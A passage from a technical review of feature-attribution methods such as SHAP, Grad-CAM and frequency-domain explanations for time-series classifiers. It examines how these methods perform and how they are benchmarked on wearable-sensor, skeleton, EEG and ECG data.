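2. Set all the channels at one time step to zero, compute the map again, and add up the absolute changes over the whole map. The total is the score for that time step. Repeat this for every step.
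3. At each time step whose score exceeds a threshold, set one channel at a time to zero and add up the changes in the map in the same way. The total is the channel's score at that step.
4. Multiply each channel's score by the score of its time step.

Suppose the network's score is a sum of separate contributions from each reading. With a baseline of zeros, the SHAP values are 3 for the accelerometer and 1 for the gyroscope at one time step, and 2 and 0 at another. Setting a reading to zero removes only its own value from the map, so the two time steps score 4 and 2. The rescaled values are then 12 and 4 at the first step and 4 and 0 at the second. The gyroscope reading with a SHAP value of 1 gets the same rescaled value as the accelerometer reading with a SHAP value of 2, because it shares a time step with a large value. The rescaled values also have no signs and no longer add up to the prediction.

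With plain gradients, the rescaled values reflect how much masking changes a neural network's gradients rather than its output. A linear model's gradients are the same for every window, so masking never changes the map and the rescaled map is blank.

The method nevertheless improved the scores in the original tests. The table shows results for the temporal convolutional network on two kinds of dataset. The map score is the area under the precision-recall curve, where higher is better. The accuracy score is the area under the accuracy curve as the program masks readings, and a lower score means that accuracy falls more steeply.

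| Method | Map score, fixed box | Accuracy score, fixed box | Map score, moving box | Accuracy score, moving box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.331 | 64.9 | 0.225 | 95.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.294 | 64.0 | 0.241 | 92.9 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 68.3 | 0.288 | 94.1 |
| Plain gradient, rescaled | 0.399 | 62.2 | 0.335 | 84.0 |

Rescaling did not help GradientSHAP or SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the window. Both methods use random draws, so two maps of the same window differ even without masking, and rescaling counts that difference as evidence.

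The procedure also takes a lot of computation. For the wrist device, the full version requires 128 maps for the time steps and up to 768 more for the channels. Scoring each channel only once, over the whole window, reduces the total to 134 maps. If each map comes from permutation sampling with 76,900 runs of the network, even this reduced version requires about 10 million runs.

Later work did not clearly reproduce the improvement. Höllig, Thoma and Grimm (2023), in *XTSC-Bench*, generated 60 single-channel and 60 multichannel datasets in the same way and trained a convolutional network and an LSTM on each. They tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, GradientSHAP and feature occlusion with and without rescaling. Without rescaling, the methods were slightly better at ranking informative readings highest. Rescaling had mixed effects on the share of total attribution that fell on informative readings.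 On single-channel data, it raised that share for plain gradients and lowered it for GradientSHAP. The rescaled maps marked slightly fewer readings, which makes them easier to read.

Höllig and colleagues averaged over many datasets and two types of network, whereas the table above covers one network and two layouts, so the original gain may be real but limited to cases like those in the table. They also found that every method located the evidence less well in multichannel data than in single-channel data, which confirms the broader problem. They mistakenly list Grad-CAM among the methods in the 2020 benchmark.

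### Evidence from later benchmarks

Attribution maps can also mark too little of the evidence, rather than every channel. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations*, report this on a synthetic task called rare time. Shapley value sampling and integrated gradients both had a precision of 1.00 but a recall of only 0.13, so nearly everything they ranked highly was relevant, but they gave most of the evidence low scores. Extrmask, a method that learns which readings to hide, had the same precision and a recall of 0.88.

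Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 add little about channels. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* used only single-channel signals. *TimeSliver* (2026) records the correct answer as one yes-or-no value per time step, so its scores cannot show whether a method picks the wrong channel. *xaitimesynth* (2026), a Python package for testing attributions on synthetic signals, may make these tests easier to repeat.

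*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) addresses the objection that a network may not use the planted evidence. The researchers build each signal from parts, remove one part at a time, and treat the drop in the trained network's output as that part's true importance. Because the signals are synthetic, they can remove a part without making the signal look artificial. They report significant limitations in the nine methods they tested on images, tables and single-channel time series.

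Miró-Nicolau and colleagues base their standard on the network's behaviour, but other standards are also reasonable. The alarm described earlier sounds for either a jolt or a fast rotation. When both occur, their standard would set the true importance of each to 0, while the exact Shapley values are 0.5 each. A low score for SHAP can therefore reflect a different definition of importance rather than a faulty estimate.

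### Fading attributions in recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads the window one step at a time, so the gradient for an early reading has to pass back through every later step. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, analysed how it shrinks on the way. At each step, an LSTM multiplies its stored state by a forget gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1. The gradient picks up a similar factor at each step back:

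$$\text{gradient for } x_t = a\,F_T\,F_{T-1}\cdots F_{t+1}\,b_t$$

Here $x_t$ contains the readings at step $t$, and $T$ is the last step. $F_i$ is the rate at which the network's state after step $i$ changes with its state one step earlier, $b_t$ is the rate at which the state after step $t$ changes with the readings at that step, and $a$ is the rate at which the class score changes with the final state. The gradient for the first of the wrist device's 128 steps shrinks to less than two millionths of its original size if each $F_i$ is 0.9, and to 28% if each is 0.99.

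A small gradient for an early reading is correct if the network has not retained that reading. Ismail and colleagues tested for this with synthetic windows of 100 steps and 100 channels. When the informative block lay in steps 0 to 30, the LSTM was 53% accurate, so it had not learned the task, and a map that did not highlight the block was correct. When the block lay in steps 30 to 70, the LSTM was 98.6% accurate. It must have used the middle of the window, because everything after the block was noise, but the map showed importance only in the last few steps.

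This map's overlap score of 0.000 is weaker evidence than the picture. The score compares the map's values directly with the sizes of the readings, so a map with the right shape but very small values would also score close to zero.

Saturation, described earlier, may explain how the LSTM could depend on readings with almost no gradient. Exact Shapley values would still credit those readings. But in the 2020 benchmark, Shapley value sampling did no better than the other methods on the LSTM.

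Ismail and colleagues found the same bias in brain scans of people performing tasks. They trained an LSTM to recognise the task from a recording that ended with a rest period. The rest period contained no useful information, since a network trained on it alone performed at chance, yet it accounted for more than 70% of the readings that the LSTM's map ranked in the top tenth. Removing that top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%, while removing the top tenth chosen by a different network's map lowered it by 6%. The other network's map was therefore better at identifying the readings the LSTM relied on.

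That other network used input-cell attention, the remedy in the paper's title. At each time step, the cell receives weighted combinations of all the readings so far, which gives the gradient a direct path back to early ones. In the synthetic test, its maps showed the block wherever it occurred. This remedy requires changing and retraining the network, so it cannot explain an LSTM already in use. The network was also less accurate than an LSTM with a more common form of attention when the block's position varied between windows (78% versus 100%).

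### Overlapping windows and reordered channels

Activity-recognition systems usually cut a recording into overlapping windows, so the same reading can receive two or more attributions. In *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, Balestra, Li and Müller (2023) tested whether these attributions agree. They took five single-channel datasets and placed each signal in a larger input with four channels and two-thirds more time steps, filling the rest with random noise. They then moved the signal to the start, middle or end of the input and compared the attributions for the same readings. In a separate test, they swapped the signal's channel with a noise channel.

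The measure of agreement is Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two maps rank all the readings in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. A value of 0.2 means the maps agree on the order of 60% of the pairs of readings. The table gives the range of averages over the five datasets and three attribution methods: feature permutation, feature ablation and integrated gradients.

| Network | Signal moved in time | Channels swapped |
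|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.48 to 0.95 | 0.45 to 0.97 |
| Temporal convolutional network | −0.03 to 0.48 | 0.07 to 0.68 |
| Transformer | −0.11 to 0.32 | 0.04 to 0.54 |

The LSTM's maps agreed best because they put most of the importance on the last time steps, wherever the signal was. On a dataset of electricity demand, the permutation maps had an average $\tau$ of 0.94, yet when the signal was in the middle or at the end of the input, none of the top-ranked readings were part of it. Permutation and ablation do not use gradients, so the LSTM itself may have relied on the last steps in these cases.

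Two faithful maps of the same moment can also differ. Suppose a network's score is the largest reading in the window. If the readings are 1, 3 and 2, a faithful map credits the 3. If the window moves forward and a reading of 5 enters, the score depends on the 5, and a gradient map assigns zero to the earlier readings. In the experiment, only noise surrounded the signal, so useful new evidence cannot explain the low agreement between maps. Kendall's $\tau$ may account for part of the low agreement because it counts every pair of readings equally, including pairs with attributions near zero, whose order is arbitrary.

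A more serious weakness of the channel test is that Balestra and colleagues trained new networks after swapping the channels. If they had instead kept the original network and swapped its input weights to match, its predictions would have stayed the same, and integrated gradients, for example, would have given exactly the swapped map. The disagreement in the table therefore includes the ordinary differences between two training runs. Comparing against networks retrained on the original channel order would have shown how much of the disagreement was due to the swap.

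To check an installed network without retraining it, an engineer can shift the window a few steps at a time and plot each map against recording time instead of position in the window. A peak that stays with an event is more credible than one that stays at the end of the window.

### Evidence in the frequency of a signal

Some networks classify a signal by how fast it oscillates, which no single reading can show. *Time series saliency maps* (Kechris, Dan and Atienza, 2026) illustrates this with a hand-built network that separates waves of about 1 Hz from waves of about 4 Hz. The network has two filters, one that passes only frequencies below 2.5 Hz and one that passes only frequencies above it. It applies ReLU to each filtered signal and averages the result over time to get the class scores.

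For a 1 Hz wave of height 1 that the first filter passes unchanged, the score is $1/\pi$, or about 0.32. Grad-CAM on this network marks every crest of the filtered wave. In a two-second window, the map has two bumps for the 1 Hz wave and eight for the 4 Hz wave. Each map is accurate, but viewers have to count the bumps to guess that the frequency mattered. If the wave shifts by half a cycle, the bumps and gaps swap places, but the prediction stays the same. SHAP values for single readings have the same limitation because none of them refers to a frequency. An attribution by frequency assigns the whole 0.32 to 1 Hz.

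In *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023) attribute a network's predictions to frequencies in the signal without retraining the network. They add two layers in front of it. The first applies a Fourier transform, which writes the signal as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the second converts the result back to the original signal. The predictions therefore stay the same, but an attribution method can treat the frequencies between the two layers as the inputs.

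If a method has already scored the readings, the program can pass those scores on to the frequencies. Let $x_{n,k}$ be the part of reading $x_n$ that comes from the wave with frequency $k$, and $R_n$ the reading's attribution. The attribution of the frequency is

$$R_k = \sum_n \frac{x_{n,k}}{x_n}\,R_n$$

For example, if a slow wave contributes 2 and a fast wave 1 to a reading of 3, the reading's attribution of 6 is split in the same proportion, with 4 going to the slow wave and 2 to the fast wave. This formula suits methods that multiply each reading by a coefficient, such as integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros. It also suits layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the network and divides it at each unit in proportion to the inputs' contributions. SHAP can use the added layers directly, with frequencies as players. Grad-CAM doesn't produce scores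 for individual readings, so there is nothing to divide among the frequencies.

Vielhaben and colleagues tested the method on sums of sine waves in which the class depended on which of four frequencies were present. The network was 99.9% accurate. In the time domain, the attributions spread over the whole signal. In the frequency domain, 94% of the positive attribution fell on the correct frequencies, or 80% when the signals contained much more noise. Plain gradients reached only 51% and 46%, respectively. Dividing the signal into short pieces shows when each frequency mattered, but identifies the frequencies less precisely. With pieces a tenth of the signal's length, the share of positive attribution on the correct frequencies fell from 94% to 36%.

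The researchers also created a known fault in a network trained on recordings of spoken digits by adding low-pitched noise to every spoken zero in the training data. The trained network then classified 98% of noisy recordings as zero, whatever the digit. Its time map differed from a normal network's map mainly in the silence before and after the word. In the frequency map, the importance was between 0 and 50 Hz, where the noise was.

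Their result for an ECG network is less certain. The time map of a normal beat highlighted the sharp spike that a cardiologist would look at. In the frequency domain, however, frequency zero, which is the signal's mean, had the highest attribution in 44% of the test beats. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that the network relied on a shortcut, much like the constant offset in the loose-strap example. But the attributions compare the signal with zero, so if all beats have a similar positive mean, the mean can receive a large share without helping to separate the classes, as the steady gyroscope rotation did earlier. Shifting a beat's mean and checking whether the prediction changes would test the conclusion directly.

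### Choosing the domain of the explanation

Cross-domain integrated gradients, the method of Kechris and colleagues, extends the idea to other ways of decomposing a signal. The user chooses a transform $T$ that can be reversed, such as the Fourier transform. The program moves in a straight line from the transformed baseline $\hat z$ to the transformed window $z = T(x)$, converts each point back into a signal, and accumulates the gradients:

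$$IG_i = (z_i - \hat z_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(T^{-1}(\hat z + u(z-\hat z))\big)}{\partial z_i}\,du$$

This version applies to real-valued components. Fourier components are complex numbers, so the paper derives a corresponding formula for them. In both cases, the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. For the Fourier transform, Kechris and colleagues show that the result is equivalent to combining a virtual inspection layer with ordinary integrated gradients. The method therefore offers something new only for other transforms, such as one that separates a trend from seasonal variation.

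Frequency attributions were computed for a network that estimates heart rate from an optical wrist sensor. In one window, where the network's error was 0.9 beats per minute, they highlighted the heart rate and twice that frequency, as expected. In another, where the error was 27 beats per minute, they highlighted frequencies unrelated to the heart, showing that the network was relying on interference.

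Deleting the top 3% of frequencies changed the estimates by 66 beats per minute on average, compared with 10 for deleting the top 3% of time steps. This comparison favours frequencies, because each frequency affects every reading and a heartbeat signal is concentrated in very few frequencies. Deleting random frequencies is a fairer control and changed the estimates by only 9 beats per minute, so the network's output did depend on the frequencies with the highest attributions.

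Vielhaben and colleagues' method gives each channel its own frequencies, so the map cannot show that two channels mattered together. Other transforms combine information from several channels. For a network that detects epileptic seizures from scalp electrodes, Kechris and colleagues used independent component analysis, which separates the mixed electrode signals into statistically independent sources. Keeping only the highest-ranked source changed the predicted seizure probability by 0.07 on average, while keeping only a randomly chosen source changed it by 0.44.

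The user still has to choose a suitable transform, and Kechris and colleagues warn that a poor choice can produce clean-looking but misleading maps. In their tests, the best choice varied between datasets. They compared the Fourier transform with the cepstrum, which is based on the logarithm of the frequencies' strengths. They scored each by replacing important components and adding up the resulting changes in the prediction. When they used average values as replacements, the Fourier version scored 0.77 and the cepstrum 0.24 on one dataset, but 0.14 and 0.80 on another.

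Other methods hide parts of the frequency content and observe the output. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) describes two of them. FreqRISE hides random sets of frequencies and needs only the network's inputs and outputs, but it requires many samples and its maps are often noisy. FLEXtime avoids both problems by learning which frequency bands to keep, but it gives one set of bands for the whole window, so it would not show when a walker starts running.

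## Comparisons on body movement and physiological signals

Two studies scored Grad-CAM and SHAP on recordings of body movement and reached opposite results. Tempel and colleagues found that altering the joints Grad-CAM ranked highest reduced a network's accuracy more than altering those SHAP ranked highest, while Saleh and Tabatabaei found that SHAP scored higher for fall detection. Both studies used joint positions extracted from video or depth-camera recordings, and the evidence from worn sensors is less direct. In studies of heart and brain signals, which method does best depends on what is measured.

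### Actions and infant movements

The study by Tempel and colleagues, a 2024 preprint published in *Applied Intelligence* in 2025, used graph networks on two datasets. The first, NTU RGB+D, has 56,880 recordings of 60 everyday actions. The researchers chose three of these actions to explain, including picking something up and putting on a shoe. The second has 557 videos of infants aged 9 to 18 weeks with medical risk factors for cerebral palsy, filmed in the United States, Norway, Belgium and India. A network that predicts cerebral palsy from such videos received the positions of 29 body points in five-second windows.

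The study used Grad-CAM maps from two late layers, a convolution over time and an attention layer, and estimated SHAP values using DeepSHAP with 100 background samples. The two methods ranked the joints differently. At one moment in a recording of someone picking something up, SHAP mainly highlighted the head and shoulders, while Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the left limbs.

The infant data showed more agreement, but it depended on the Grad-CAM layer. For one infant with cerebral palsy, SHAP and Grad-CAM at the attention layer both ranked the two knees highest. For one infant without cerebral palsy, SHAP ranked the right index finger and right knee highest, which matched Grad-CAM at the convolutional layer instead. Choosing the layer after seeing both maps gives two chances to find a match.

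Tempel and colleagues also compared Grad-CAM maps across layers, correlating the map from the final attention layer with maps from the network's four input branches, one for each kind of movement data. Rank correlations ranged from −0.14 to 0.08 for the everyday actions and from −0.14 to 0.16 for the infants. The researchers conclude that SHAP is better for attributing a prediction to individual inputs.

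The correlations are weak support for that conclusion because their standard is the final attention layer. In the infant network, this layer weights whole frames and activates all the joints in an important frame together, so it gives little information about which joints matter. Even the convolutional layer in the same late part of the network had a correlation of only −0.13 with it. A map from an early layer could therefore differ from the attention layer's map and still be correct. The late layers no longer separate the four kinds of input, which is a better reason to prefer SHAP for this purpose.

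Grad-CAM was much faster than SHAP. It took 0.06 hours for one everyday action and 0.35 hours for the infant data, while a single SHAP run took 3.22 and 3.25 hours. SHAP needed five runs because the graphics card could hold only 20 of the 100 background samples at once. All five would take about 16 hours on each dataset, roughly 270 times as long as Grad-CAM for the everyday action and 46 times as long for the infant data. However, SHAP scores all four kinds of input, while the Grad-CAM time covers a single layer.

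### A test that alters the network's joint weights

Tempel and colleagues tested the rankings by altering the network instead of the recordings. A graph network has a learned weight for each joint, which controls how strongly that joint's data count when the network combines neighbouring joints. They changed the weights of up to ten joints, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how much accuracy fell.

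On the three everyday actions, both methods beat a random ranking. Altering the joints that Grad-CAM ranked as important caused a larger loss on all three than altering those SHAP ranked as important. SHAP did as well or better for the first few joints, but its effect levelled off after about six joints for picking something up and four for putting on a shoe. When the researchers altered the joints ranked as unimportant, SHAP did better on picking something up and slightly worse on the other two actions.

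On the infant data, the choice of layer for Grad-CAM mattered most. Performance dropped sharply with Grad-CAM's ranking from the convolutional layer, especially after four joints, and steadily with SHAP's ranking. Grad-CAM's ranking from the attention layer gave erratic results.

The researchers warn that this test may favour Grad-CAM, which takes its gradients at the joints inside the network and needs no reference data. To see how this bias could arise, suppose a score is the sum of two joints' activations, each with a weight of 1. The knee's activation is 5, its usual value, and the hand's is 3, though its usual value is 0. Grad-CAM ranks the knee first. SHAP, with the usual movement as its baseline, gives the hand 3 and the knee 0. Setting the knee's weight to zero lowers the score by 5, while doing the same for the hand lowers it by 3, so the test favours Grad-CAM's ranking. SHAP's ranking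 is also correct, but it explains what was unusual about the recording.

Removing a weight here has the same effect as setting an activation to zero, which is the reference value Grad-CAM implicitly uses. The test therefore favors Grad-CAM, much as a perturbation test that uses SHAP's own baseline favors SHAP. Altering the joint positions in the recordings would have shown whether Grad-CAM's lead depends on this advantage.

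Another weakness is that, for the everyday actions, Tempel and colleagues averaged each joint's score over the whole recording and altered the joint's weight throughout. A hand that matters only in the half-second when it grasps an object may then have a lower average than a joint that matters slightly all the time. Tempel and colleagues suggest testing shorter segments separately.

### Fall detection

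Saleh and Tabatabaei trained a small LSTM on a subset of the same NTU RGB+D dataset to distinguish falls from other actions. The network received three coordinates for each of 25 joints and was 94.3% accurate. They ranked joint–time pairs by attribution, replaced the highest-ranked with zeros and recorded how far the predicted probability dropped. In their version of the area under the perturbation curve, a higher score means a steeper drop. Grad-CAM scored 0.82, SHAP scored 0.89, and T-SHAP, their smoothed version of SHAP, scored 0.91.

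It is unclear whether these scores describe the same network. One passage states that the researchers applied Grad-CAM to a convolutional classifier, and another that they evaluated all the methods on identical model predictions. The difference matters because the paper also gives SHAP scores for other networks:

| Network | Accuracy | Explanation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 94.3% | Smoothed SHAP | 0.91 |
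| LSTM | 94.3% | SHAP | 0.89 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 86.4% | SHAP | 0.85 |
| One-dimensional convolutional network | 85% | SHAP | 0.80 |
| Unclear | – | Grad-CAM | 0.82 |

If the Grad-CAM results are for the one-dimensional convolutional network, Grad-CAM did slightly better than SHAP on that network. SHAP's apparent advantage would then come from its results on the LSTM.

Comparing scores between networks is risky because they can reflect how well each network classifies. *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (2026) compares two ECG networks, one given colour-coded heartbeats and the other monochrome ones. In the colour network, the median faithfulness of one gradient method was 0.698 for at-risk beats that the network detected and −0.092 for those it missed. Across methods, faithfulness had a rank correlation of 0.91 to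 0.96 with the predicted probability of risk. The colour network's explanations seemed more faithful, but among the 20 beats that both networks classified correctly, this advantage disappeared, and for GradientSHAP and two other methods it reversed.

Replacing readings with zeros causes further problems in the fall study. Saleh and Tabatabaei centred the coordinates on the hip before training, so zeroing a joint moves it to the hip instead of removing it. If the program zeroes the head for a single frame, the head jumps to the pelvis and back. Someone lying on the floor has all their joints at roughly hip height, so zeros in the vertical coordinate can resemble the end of a fall. The test could then underestimate the importance of the readings after the person lands.

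Saleh and Tabatabaei's data preparation could also favour SHAP. They describe padding short recordings with zeros, so the training data may have included frames where every coordinate was zero. Grad-CAM on an LSTM or a one-dimensional convolutional network gives one score per moment rather than one per joint, so removing its highest-ranked readings would tend to blank out whole frames, which resemble padding. SHAP can pick out single joints, and zeroing those creates distorted bodies that were not in the training data. This distortion could partly explain a larger drop in probability for SHAP.

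The evidence for smoothing is weaker than the gain from 0.89 to 0.91 suggests. Averaging over three frames lowered the score from 0.89 to 0.85, while five frames gave 0.91 and seven gave 0.93. The researchers describe a consistent improvement with window size, which omits the initial drop. Smoothing also groups the highest-ranked readings into longer runs, and zeroing a run may disturb an LSTM more than zeroing the same number of scattered readings. A control that smooths random scores would help separate this effect from better attribution.

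The paper's list of actions also appears to be wrong. It gives classes 43 to 46 as falling, sitting, standing and picking up, but Tempel and colleagues, who used the same dataset, give picking up as class 6. In the dataset's numbering, classes 44 to 46 are gestures of pain, in which people touch their head, chest or back. If the researchers selected recordings by these numbers, the network learned to tell falls from gestures that people usually make while standing. That is easier than telling falls from sitting down or bending over, where the body also drops, so the network may have relied on simpler evidence.

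SHAP was fast enough for live monitoring in this study, taking 12 to 20 milliseconds per explanation. In Tempel and colleagues' work on everyday actions, a single SHAP run took about 37 seconds per recording on NTU RGB+D, which has 316 validation recordings per class. SHAP's speed therefore depends heavily on the network, the background data and the estimator.

### Worn sensors

Joint positions and worn-sensor signals differ in ways that affect explanations. A joint position shows where a limb is, so a viewer can draw the attribution on a skeleton. An accelerometer measures movement and gravity together, and its axes turn with the device. Kundu and colleagues consider Grad-CAM particularly suitable for activity recognition with convolutional networks and describe its explanations as locally faithful, but skeleton results support that view only indirectly.

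*VCHAR* (Sun, Salami Pargoo and colleagues, 2024) compared Grad-CAM and SHAP, mostly on data from body-worn sensors, by how well people felt they understood the explanations. One of its three datasets came from accelerometers on the arm, hip and wrists of people preparing food. Another came from devices worn on the neck, wrist and waist during falls and ordinary activities. For each dataset, 100 people answered six questions, three of them about explanations of the model's decisions, and rated the explanations from 1 to 5.

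Participants rated Grad-CAM lower than SHAP. Sun and colleagues attribute this to SHAP's display, which marked important stretches of the sensor signal, while the Grad-CAM heat map showed the contributions of different sensors. Participants rated the researchers' own system, VCHAR, highest, with median scores of 4.2, 3.8 and 4.5 on the three datasets. VCHAR generates a video of the activity and highlights the most important sensor, such as the one on the left foot when someone opens a fridge.

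VCHAR calculates the importance of each sensor from gradients, much as Grad-CAM does. Gradient-based explanations therefore received both the lowest and the highest ratings, depending on how the researchers displayed them. The ratings are evidence about the effect of presentation and don't show whether Grad-CAM or SHAP is more faithful.

Other studies of wearable sensors use only one of the two methods. *Deep Multimodal Wearable Sensor Fusion for Detection of Body-Focused Repetitive Behaviors* (2026) applies DeepSHAP to a network that combines motion, temperature and distance sensors. DeepSHAP scores fixed information, such as age, and features that the network has already computed by summarising each sensor's sequence. The scores can therefore rank the types of sensor but cannot show when the important movement occurred.

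That study also adds up the absolute SHAP values of the features in each group, which favours sensor types that supply many features.

### Simulated brain signals

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Nobody knows exactly which part of a real recording a network should use, so *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG* (Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal, 2023) compared 12 explanation methods on simulated recordings with known signals. Each recording lasted one second and had 62 channels. The methods included Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT (the basis of DeepSHAP), but not SHAP.

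The researchers planted three kinds of evidence and varied the noise. They tested precision in time with brief peaks that differed between classes in timing, direction or source. They tested frequency with bursts of oscillation in four frequency bands, and location with a source in either the left or the right half of the brain.

DeepLIFT located the peaks in time most accurately, while Grad-CAM was close to the worst. The network's structure helps to explain Grad-CAM's poor result. The network halved the time resolution four times, so neighbouring positions in its late feature maps were 64 milliseconds apart, while the shortest planted peak was about 50 milliseconds wide. Each position also depended on at least half a second of signal. Grad-CAM was also among the weakest methods on the frequency task.

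Grad-CAM was among the most accurate methods for location on the scalp, though its accuracy fell faster than the others' when the noise was very strong. This network kept its channels separate until a late layer, but the researchers point out that many EEG networks mix them at the start, which rules out this use of Grad-CAM.

The location score also favours broad maps. Every electrode picks up some of the signal from a source, so the researchers measured each map's cosine similarity to the full pattern across the scalp. If the true strengths at four electrodes are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, a map that gives all four the same value has a similarity of 0.89, although it contains no information about where the source is. This may be why some methods scored well on location even though their maps hardly changed when the researchers randomised the labels or the network's weights. Grad-CAM's maps did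 change, so its location result is more credible.

The good results for DeepLIFT apply only partly to SHAP. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal used a baseline of zeros, and DeepSHAP with the same single baseline should behave similarly. With a background of real recordings, DeepSHAP's maps could be quite different. Kernel SHAP uses an entirely different method, so the experiment does not show how well it would perform.

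### Real brain signals

*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (Šarčević and Frid, 2026) applies Grad-CAM, DeepSHAP and three other methods to a convolutional network that detects depression from 19-channel EEG recordings of 70 patients and 70 healthy people. The network processed two-second segments, and the researchers averaged the attributions over segments and people to compare channels.

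The gradient-based methods largely agreed with those that alter the input, but DeepSHAP gave a noticeably different distribution. Several methods repeatedly highlighted the frontal, temporal and posterior regions, especially on the right side. The methods that agreed may share assumptions that DeepSHAP does not, so their agreement does not show that DeepSHAP was wrong. Because the network's filters combined all 19 channels, any channel ranking from Grad-CAM depends on the layer used or on an added step. That choice could affect how well Grad-CAM agrees with the other methods.

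The same estimator can also do well on one network and badly on another. *EEG-Xplain* (2026) tested SHAP on five large pretrained EEG models by dividing recordings into patches of time and comparing SHAP's ranking of the patches with a ranking by the drop in the model's confidence. For one type of abnormal brain activity, the rank correlation was 1.00 for one model, 0.80 for another, and between 0.03 and 0.20 for the remaining three. The exact values mean little because the samples were tiny. Some models had only five items, and swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking of five lowers the correlation from 1.0 to 0.9. Still, a good score for SHAP on one EEG model is weak evidence that it will do well on another.

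### Heartbeats

ECGs offer a better standard because cardiologists know which parts of a heartbeat matter for many diagnoses. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram*, Suh, Kim and colleagues (2022) used an 18-layer convolutional network to detect premature beats in single-lead recordings of about eight seconds, in which every beat had a label. They explained only recordings that the network classified correctly with a probability above 90%, so that misclassifications could not distort the comparison.

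The evaluation used three scores. The overlap score compares the highest-ranked readings with the readings in the abnormal beats. The pointing score is the proportion of maps whose highest value falls on an abnormal beat. The degradation score comes from a perturbation test that replaces each reading in a short stretch of the signal with the mean of that stretch.

| Method | Overlap | Pointing | Degradation |
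|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Random scores | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.00 |

Suh and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is the most appropriate of the 11 methods they tested. Its large lead over DeepSHAP comes from the two scores that depend on the labelled beats. The two methods were almost equal on the perturbation test, which comes closer to measuring faithfulness. The overlap score rewards maps that cover the whole beat, including its flat parts, as Grad-CAM's broad peaks do. A map that marks only the few readings the network used would score badly.

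A premature beat comes too early, so a network could recognise it by the short gap after the previous beat as well as by its shape. Suh and colleagues set the boundary of the labelled region halfway between neighbouring beats, which leaves part of that gap outside it. If the network used that part, a faithful map would mark it and could lose points.

Kernel SHAP did poorly on all three scores, which is consistent with its weakness on long signals such as these recordings of 2,049 readings. The ranking of Grad-CAM and DeepSHAP is less certain, because DeepSHAP did much better than Grad-CAM in the ECG test by Arends and colleagues.

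Gradient-based SHAP estimators can also miss parts of a heartbeat where the signal is low. In *Beyond Local Inspection*, Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) trained a separate convolutional network for each of four heart conditions and tested 13 gradient-based methods, but not Grad-CAM. They averaged the explanations over many heartbeats and measured how much of the positive attribution fell in the regions that medical guidelines specify.

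| Condition | Region in the guidelines | Random | DeepSHAP | GradientSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrioventricular block | Low signal before the main spike | 34.0% | 58.3% | 55.5% |
| Ischaemia (poor blood supply) | Low signal after the main spike | 38.1% | 14.7% | 34.7% |
| Right bundle branch block | The main spike | 31.9% | 91.1% | 87.0% |
| Left bundle branch block | The main spike | 31.9% | 93.6% | 83.5% |

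DeepSHAP did very well when the diagnosis depended on the main spike, but did worse than random scores for ischaemia. Testing it only on the two bundle branch blocks would not have revealed this problem, so Gumpfer and colleagues rank methods by their worst result rather than their average.

They trace the bias to methods that multiply by the reading or by its difference from a baseline, which gives large readings more weight. Suppose a heartbeat has a spike of 1 followed by a reading of 0.1, and the score is the spike plus 5 times the later reading. With a baseline of zeros, the SHAP values are 1 for the spike and 0.5 for the later reading, so the spike ranks first. If a normal heartbeat has a spike of 1 followed by a reading of 0, using it as the baseline changes the values to 0 and 0.5. The later reading now ranks first, and its slight rise is what separates this heartbeat from a normal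 one. Changing the baseline may therefore correct some of the bias without replacing SHAP.

This experiment measures plausibility, as Gumpfer and colleagues acknowledge, so a low score does not prove that a map is unfaithful. But the choice of method greatly affected the score. On the same ischaemia network, one version of layer-wise relevance propagation put 4.6% of its attribution in the expected region, while a version that used only the sign of each reading put 63.8% there.

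The same bias could have lowered DeepSHAP's overlap score in the study by Suh and colleagues. An eight-second recording contains many normal beats with tall spikes, and DeepSHAP may score these spikes higher than the flatter parts of an abnormal beat. Grad-CAM multiplies gradients by activations instead of raw readings, so it can avoid this bias if the network's filters respond more to a beat's shape than to its height.

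### Grad-CAM for time and SHAP for channels

Some researchers use Grad-CAM to find the important moments and SHAP to rank the channels. *Explainable Temporal Deep Learning for EEG‐Based Depression Detection Using Resting‐State Brain Dynamics* does this for a network with convolutional and recurrent layers, trained on two-second EEG segments from 106 people. Two electrodes at the front of the head ranked highest under Kernel SHAP, which was run with 100 background samples and 500 test segments.

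The study treats the match between its ranking and earlier research on frontal brain activity as support for the network's relevance to depression. But electrodes at the front of the head also pick up eye movements most strongly. The researchers removed components that correlated with eye signals, though some eye activity may have remained, and a network that used it could produce the same ranking. Removing the front electrodes or adding simulated blinks would be a more direct test than comparing the ranking with the literature.

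Using the two methods together is convenient because a Grad-CAM map from a one-dimensional network shows importance over time but doesn't separate the channels, while SHAP needs few players to rank them. Tempel and colleagues call the methods complementary because SHAP gives the "why" and Grad-CAM the "where". SHAP can also show where if its players are time segments, but neither method explains how the network combined the evidence.

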